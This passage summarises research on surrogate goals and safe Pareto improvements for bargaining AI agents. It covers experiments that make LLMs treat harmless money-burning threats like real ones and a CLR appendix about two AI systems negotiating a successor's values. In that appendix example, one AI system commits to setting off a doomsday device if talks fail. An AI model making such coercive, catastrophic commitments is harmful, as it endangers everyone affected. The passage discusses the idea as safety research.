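Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) reported the first experiments on this idea in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a language model's user, for example by promising to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business. Each scenario had a second version in which the threatener threatens to burn the same amount of money instead. They aimed to make the model give in to both versions equally often.

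Instructing the model to treat threats to burn money like ordinary threats worked badly. Two other methods worked much better. One trained the model on its own answers to the ordinary threats. The other split the task into three separate requests: decide whether the message threatens to burn money, rewrite it as an ordinary threat if so, and then answer the rewritten message. Because the last request leaves out the original message, the model can't treat the threat less seriously for being harmless.

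The researchers also checked for side effects in 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models. In a third version of each threat, the threatened act was pointless, such as spending $100 on pineapple pizzas, and the three-step method didn't make models more likely to give in.

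These results show that a model can treat a harmless threat like a real one, at least when it can only give in or refuse. The models tested were old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Oesterheld and colleagues didn't test whether a threatener would choose to burn money instead of attacking the user. If the system cares equally about both, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, so the designers might have to make the system slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats.

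### Keeping the demands but not the war

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how two sides bargain that leaves both better off whatever strategies they started with. Anthony DiGiovanni gives another example in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Two sides could make the same demands as before but agree that if bargaining fails, they will accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting. They wouldn't have to agree on what division is fair.

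An appendix to *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies the idea to a doomsday threat. Two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands 50 percent and the other 80 percent. These demands are incompatible, and the system demanding 80 percent has committed to setting off a doomsday device if they can't agree. Each could add a rule to its strategy that if they end up in conflict and both have this rule, they will still compete for control, but without the device. Neither has to lower its demand, and both survive more often.

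Each side might still refuse to add the rule, because if losing a conflict becomes less terrible, the other side may risk demanding more. DiGiovanni describes conditions under which both would agree, but one is that each can check what the other would have demanded without the rule. The two might also favor different rules and fail to settle on one. A system that has already committed to setting off the device, with no exceptions, can't add the rule later.
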